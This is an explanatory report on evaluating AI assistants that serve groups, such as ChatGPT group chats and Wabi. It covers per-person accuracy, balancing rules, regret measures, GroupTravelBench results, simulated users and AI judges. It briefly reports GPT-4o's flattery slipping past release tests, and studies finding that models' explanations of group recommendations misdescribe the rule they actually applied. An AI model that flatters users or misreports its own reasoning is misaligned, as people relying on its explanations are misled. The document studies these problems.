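Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI let people add up to 20 others to a ChatGPT conversation. Each participant sets up a profile with a name, username and photo. The group can search the web, share files and create images, and OpenAI suggests using the chats to plan trips or work together. Messages between people don't count towards usage limits, so a group can talk at length and call on ChatGPT only when needed. Axios also mentions a competing group assistant from Continua.

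EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that Wabi opened its shared assistant to the public on 19 October 2026. Wabi's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, previously started the companion chatbot Replika. People set up a chat for a particular activity and invite others. The assistant can help them plan a trip or make a shared calendar or tracker inside the conversation.

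These features make it possible to learn a group's preferences, but they aren't evidence that the assistants do so. ChatGPT can use a profile to identify who wrote each message, but that doesn't show whether it estimates each person's preferences separately. An advertised ability to plan a group trip also doesn't show that anyone trained the model on conversations with several people, or on whether each of them was happy with the plan.

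Yang and colleagues explain that developers normally train chatbots on conversations with a single user. None of the interfaces they tested offered separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into a single user's turn and label each with a name. A company can build a good group assistant on such a model, but it has to add its own way of storing identities and permissions.

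Shared assistants may also have access to sensitive information nobody has mentioned in the chat. EconoTimes reports that Wabi's users can connect their email, calendars or financial accounts for certain tasks. If Ella connected her bank account to such an assistant, it could learn that she was short of money even if she never told it so in a private message. She might have meant only to let it split a bill, so her permission to read the account should not count as permission to use her balance when choosing where the group eats.

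## Testing whether the system serves the group

A system that serves a group is hard to test because there is no agreed correct answer. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing one. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with maps, includes tasks in which several people need a place to meet. An agent passes if it names the place on a hidden answer key, and whether the place suits the group's budget and diets counts only as extra information. An answer key makes sense when people's constraints leave one suitable place, but not when people want different things.

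A single score doesn't solve the problem either. If a team judges the lunch assistant by total value, it has already decided in favour of A, and if it judges by the value to the worst-off person, in favour of B. The score is also another hand-picked metric, so it can miss whatever nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. A team can learn more by asking four questions and testing each one separately.

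| Question | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system predict each person's choices? | Compare its predictions with choices it hasn't seen, person by person | Whether those choices reflect what people want |
| Does it apply its balancing rule as stated? | Give it known preferences and calculate the right result separately | Whether the rule is a good one |
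| Are people better off? | Compare the results with what the group would have done without it | Whether some people's gains justify other people's losses |
| Do people endorse the outcome and the procedure later? | Ask them once they have lived with the results | Whether the system has changed their standards |

### Predicting each person's choices

Suppose a model predicts the majority's choice for every pair of restaurants. Each of the five colleagues has three preferences, making 15 in total. The model gets all nine of the A camp's preferences right but only two of the B camp's six, because the camps agree only that B is better than C. The table compares this model with two others.

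| Model | Each of the three in the A camp | Each of the two in the B camp | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the majority's choice | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Uses the pooled ranking B, A, C | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Uses a separate ranking for each camp | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model is wrong about two people most of the time, but someone who saw only the 73 percent might think it worked fairly well for everyone, and would prefer it to the pooled ranking.

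Results for individuals need enough data to be meaningful. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time for each of 100 people, and the team tests it on 20 choices per person. By chance alone, the lowest-scoring person will probably score 45 percent or less. A team should therefore report a margin of error for each person and collect more choices from those with poor results before concluding that the model fails them.

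These tests require a record of who made each choice. The PRISM collection provides one for about 8,000 conversations, but its participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers. Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. It includes prompts that many people judged, with candidate answers deliberately made to differ, because people can't reveal different tastes by choosing between near-identical answers.

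Researchers can use either dataset to test a model on new choices by people it has learned from, or on choices by people who are new to it. The second test is harder, and the personalised reward models described earlier did poorly on it with PRISM. But both datasets contain individual judgements, and nobody in them had to accept a result chosen for a whole group, so researchers can't use them to test whether a balancing rule leaves people satisfied.

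### Taste profiles without a correct version

A written description of someone's taste is harder to test than a prediction, because many descriptions could be equally good. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify handles this problem for the profiles it gives to millions of users. A language model turns each person's listening history into a short text about their taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks.

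One of the team's tests replaces a person's profile with a random user's. A language model ranked five tracks, one of which the person later played. It scored 1 if it put that track first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average was 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the person's own profile and 0.477 with a random user's. A random order would average 0.457. So the gain came from information about the person, not just from a longer prompt. The lunch assistant's developers could swap Ana's profile with Dev's in the same way. Swapping Ana's with Ben's would be a weak test, since they like the same restaurants.

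In another test, the profile alone predicted future listening slightly less well than Spotify's existing numerical summary of each user's behaviour (0.937 against 0.956). Using both gave the highest average score, 0.962, but only about 30 percent of users got better predictions from the combination than from the numerical summary alone.

Fazelnia and colleagues also tested whether people could steer their recommendations by adding requests to their profiles. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56 to 74 percent. But "no electronic music" produced recommendations closer to electronic music, because the software that converts the text into numbers captured the topic but not the negation. A lunch assistant with this fault would suggest A when asked for "anywhere but A", and a test with only positive requests would not reveal the problem.

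The team didn't measure whether users were more satisfied. It considers its tests better suited to comparing versions of the system than to showing that a profile is good. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) describes a more direct test at the music service Deezer, in which each participating employee rated how well 17 profiles matched their taste. Twelve profiles were based on the employee's own listening and five on the listening of randomly chosen strangers, and they appeared in random order. The strangers' profiles help detect descriptions so vague that they would fit anyone.

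### Checking the balancing rule

A team can test the balancing rule without knowing what real people want. The team makes up a table of preferences, calculates the result the rule should give, and checks whether the system picks it. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, did this with 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people, each of whom rated between 5 and 50 options. They explained one of four rules to each of four small language models and asked which option should win.

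The best model, Phi-4, was right 83 percent of the time, and two of the others only 56 percent. The hardest rule was the one that protects the worst-off person, on which the models averaged 58 percent. All four models got worse once a group had 100 ratings or more. With 50 options, Phi-4 was right 57 percent of the time, or 85 percent when the prompt included three worked examples. With 400 ratings, it was right 40 percent of the time when the prompt listed them by option and 16 percent when it listed them by person. The marking was lenient, since a model passed if any option it named was among the tied winners.

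Current frontier models would probably do much better. But an ordinary program can apply any of these rules without errors, so there is little reason to leave the arithmetic to a language model. The model can estimate how much each person values each option, and a few lines of code can then choose one. An auditor can also repeat the calculation from the stored estimates.

A system's explanation cannot replace this check. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, found that language models' group recommendations often resembled those produced by adding up ratings, while their explanations usually described averaging them. The two rules agree when everyone has rated everything, but can differ when ratings are missing. If two of five colleagues give a new restaurant a 9 and all five give another a 6, the new one has the higher average, but the other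 has the higher total, 30 against 18. If the system adds up ratings but says it averages them, a colleague who relies on the explanation would wrongly expect it to recommend the new restaurant.

### Measuring whether people are better off

A person's regret is how much worse off they are with the system's choice than with the choice that is best for them. The table shows regret for the lunch group.

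| Choice | Each of the three in the A camp | Each of the two in the B camp | Mean regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Always B | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Always C | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 10 |
| A three weeks in five, B the other two | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

A has the lowest mean regret, but B has a lower worst regret than A, so reporting only one of these figures in effect chooses the restaurant. Rescaling each person's values to run from 0 to 1 also puts B ahead of A, with a mean regret of 0.36 for B and 0.40 for A.

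No choice reduces everyone's regret to zero, because no restaurant is everyone's favourite. If an assistant maximises the total and has a mean regret of 3.2, all of that regret therefore comes from the conflict between the camps and none from mistakes. To measure the loss from poor inference, a team can compare the result with what the stated rule would have achieved with perfect information. Suppose the rule is to protect the worst-off person, but the assistant wrongly thinks Dev and Ella love A and books it. The lowest value falls from 4 to 0, and the misreading causes all of that loss.

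In practice nobody has the table of true values, so a team has to compare the assistant with what the group did before. Suppose the first person to speak used to decide, and this was usually Ana, so the group mostly went to A. An assistant that always chooses B then makes two people better off and three worse off. The team can count them without a common scale, because each person only has to compare their own lunches before and after. But the count ignores the size of the gains and losses, so the team should also ask people how much the change matters to them.

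### Asking about the outcome and the procedure

A person can dislike a result and accept how the group reached it. Dev might leave most of a meal at A but think taking turns is fair. Ana might enjoy A every week and still think the assistant shouldn't always side with the majority. A survey therefore needs separate questions about the meals and the rule. It also needs to let people give their own reasons, since people want different things from an AI system even when they use the same words.

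The most informative answers come from the people who lost out. If the assistant always books A and 60 percent of the group approve, the approval may come only from the three people who got their favourite. Approval from Dev or Ella would be much stronger evidence that the procedure is acceptable.

People should also answer the survey more than once. Straight after lunch they can judge only the food, but after three months they can also judge whether the assistant keeps its promise to take turns. People who have left the group or stopped using the assistant should get the survey too. Otherwise approval can rise just because dissatisfied people have dropped out.

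### GroupTravelBench

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these measures in one benchmark. Models must find out what each person wants and plan a trip for everyone, whereas Muses-Bench, from the previous section, gives them the rules they must follow. The 650 tasks in GroupTravelBench involve groups of two to six people, such as couples, roommates or three generations of a family, visiting one to three Chinese cities for two to seven days.

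The researchers built each group's preferences as follows:

1. They took anonymised profiles of real users, along with real attractions, restaurants and ticket prices.
2. A language model wrote a table of preferences for each person, divided into things they must have, prefer, would rather avoid or refuse.
3. Close companions inherited some preferences from each other. A couple might share a budget and a liking for museums but disagree about which museum to visit.
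4. Software removed contradictions and checked that the places existed.

The resulting tables contain about 23 preferences per person. In 77 percent of the tasks, at least one person wants something that another wants to avoid, and the average task has 7.5 such conflicts.

The agent then talks to simulated users in a group chat. Each user starts by revealing one to three preferences, and the agent has to ask about the rest. It can also split the group for part of a day or ask someone to compromise. The designers decide in advance which users will compromise, and nobody does so more than twice.

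Each person gets 2 points for something they must have and 1 for something they prefer, and loses 1 or 2 points for something they wanted to avoid or refused. Breaking their budget costs another 2. Group utility is the average number of points per person after a penalty for splitting the group, and fairness is

100 × (lowest person's points) / (highest person's points).

If the lunch values are treated as points, A would have a utility of 6 and a fairness of 0, while B would have a utility of 5.6 and a fairness of 50. Reporting both scores shows the trade-off. The fairness score means little without the utility score, because a restaurant that everyone valued at 1 would have a perfect fairness of 100.

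The ratio can also be misleading when people want different amounts. Suppose one traveller has few wishes and gets all 6 of their possible points, while another gets 12 of 24. Fairness is 50 and the first traveller appears neglected, although the plan gives them everything they asked for.

The table shows results for five of the nine models. "Preferences found" is the share of people's preferences that the agent had recorded by the end. A plan is valid only if it passes nine checks on things like transport and opening hours. An AI judge scored the quality of the process.

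| Model | Group utility | Preferences found | Fairness | Valid plans | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 64% | 54.2 | 8% | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 31% | 52.1 | 7% | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 30% | 44.9 | 12% | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 31% | 48.1 | 1% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 5.72 | 22% | 47.6 | 0% | 24.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro found twice as many preferences as any other model and had the highest utility. GPT-5.1 got the second-highest score from the AI judge but ranked fifth in utility, so an agent can handle a conversation well and still give people little of what they want. Most agents rarely negotiated. On average across four models, 67 percent of tasks ended without anyone agreeing to a compromise. An agent that has found only a third of people's preferences will miss many of the conflicts it could have asked about.

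The low share of valid plans is less informative about how well the system serves a group. By far the most common errors were leaving out a journey within a city or starting it from the wrong place. Real travellers could often fix these errors by taking a taxi, but a plan that ignored one of the travellers would be harder to fix.

Fairness fell from about 75 for pairs to about 35 for groups of six. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that coordination becomes much harder as groups grow. But part of the drop comes from the formula, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually high or low score. If everyone's points were random numbers between 5 and 15, the average ratio would fall from about 73 for pairs to 48 for groups of six without any change in how the agent treats people. Comparisons between models on the same tasks don't have this problem.

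The study tested models older than the strongest now available, so current agents may score higher. The larger limitation is that no real group took any of these trips. The benchmark tests whether an agent can discover and satisfy a written table of preferences. An agent needs to do this to serve a group, but success doesn't show that the group would be happy with the plan.

### How simulated users differ from people

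Simulated users make such tests affordable. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with a small model trained to simulate users and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that a large gap remains between simulated and real conversations.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and often gave all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. Telling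 a simulator to act more like a person made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people.

Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained small models with simulated users, then tested them with people on two guessing games. In one, where the model had to guess what the user was thinking of, the smaller model scored 0.61 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people, and the larger one scored 0.56 and 0.78. People treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints, while GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe. The direction of the error therefore depends on the task, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

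The error also varies between people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete retail tasks with an AI agent. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average gap between simulated and real success rates of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers.

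The overall gaps are less certain. Seshadri and colleagues used only 18 tasks and sorted them by the agent's success in five simulated runs. The agent failed three of the tasks in all five runs but succeeded at them 30.8 percent of the time with American participants. Some of that difference could be luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 30 percent on a task has a 17 percent chance of failing it five times in a row. The comparison between dialects is more reliable because both groups did the same tasks.

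Simulated users also differ from real people in two ways that matter for tests with groups. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Chen that found that simulated customers understate the differences between real groups of customers. If simulated colleagues resemble each other more than real ones do, their conflicts will look easier to settle. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared 45 people with simulated users in a cooking task and found that the simulated users spoke to their assistant much more often. A simulated Dev might therefore object to A at once when the real Dev would say nothing, and the test would not reveal that the assistant treats silence as agreement.

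Simulators are improving. *TRACER* (2026) reports that annotators who saw a real and a simulated dialogue side by side identified the real one only 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that more realistic simulators also produced better assistants when used for training. But a simulator can write like Dev without choosing the restaurant he would choose, so a team still has to compare the simulator's decisions with those of real people.

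### How AI judges differ from people

AI judges have similar problems. In the study of airline and retail tasks, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's answers as far more human-like than its users did, and overestimated how willing they would be to use the agent again. It was also slightly too strict about whether the task had succeeded. A fixed check of the final database wasn't a good substitute for users' judgments. Users said the task had succeeded in 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed.

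*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tested whether an AI judge agreed with the researchers about which of two simulations was closer to a real user. The judge and the researchers agreed on 88 percent of pairs, excluding those the judge scored equally. Agreement was 97 percent when the judge's scores were at least three points apart, but 81 percent when they were one point apart. This kind of AI judge is therefore more useful for finding large differences than for choosing between two good systems.

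In the travel benchmark, the AI judge's ratings differed from those of individual human raters by an average of 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Cheng and colleagues compare this with 0.62, the average distance between each of three raters and the median of their ratings. But one of the three is always at the median, which makes the raters look closer to each other than they are. The average difference between two raters is exactly twice as large, at 1.24 points, so the judge was closer to the raters than they were to each other.

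A low average error doesn't show that a judge can tell good plans from bad ones. If one rater gives a 2 and another gives a 4, they differ by 2 points, but a judge that always gives a 3 is only 1 point from each of them. The ratings also can't show what the trip would be like, because the raters read conversations between an agent and simulated travellers.

### A protocol for testing

A team that wants to answer all four questions could combine these methods. Before collecting any results, it should write down its balancing rule, the measures it will report and the subgroups it will compare. It can then proceed as follows:

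1. Keep some whole groups out of training. If the assistant has learned from Ana, Ben and Chloe, a test on Dev still benefits from what they said about him.
2. Use simulated users to compare many versions of the system, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking of the versions stays the same. They also advise against testing a simulator on the conversations used to improve it.
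3. Check the balancing rule on invented preferences, including ties, missing ratings and people who say almost nothing.
4. Report accuracy and satisfaction for each person and subgroup, with margins of error, alongside the averages. In a small group, only the person concerned should see their own figures, because the others could easily work out whose they are.
5. Change one person's recorded behaviour to imitate exaggeration or pretence, run the system again, and calculate whether that person would gain by their original preferences.
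6. Test for influence by recording what people want before they start and replacing recommendations with a plain list in randomly chosen weeks.

The next step is a field trial in which the team randomly assigns groups either to get the assistant or to continue as before. It should assign whole groups, since colleagues who eat together can't have different assistants choose their lunch. The team should ask people to judge each meal afterwards, and to judge the procedure after one month and three months.

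Assigning whole groups requires a larger trial, because people who share lunches tend to give similar answers. If 30 percent of the variation in answers lies between groups of five, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many people as it would if everyone's answers were independent. To detect an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, it would need about 264 people, or 53 groups, on each side of the comparison, instead of the earlier 120 people. Because the trial measures an average effect, it would probably still miss harm to a small minority, so the team should also interview people whose ratings fall sharply.

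The team also has to decide in advance what would end the trial early. The lunch assistant's trial might stop if a private message leaks, if anyone's average rating falls by more than two points, or if anyone asks in two surveys in a row to go back to the old way of choosing. These limits have to apply to each person rather than to the group's average.

A team should stop the test at once if it discovers a leak, but it should continue to the planned end if it sees an early benefit, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If the assistant has no effect and the team checks the accumulating results ten times, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent.
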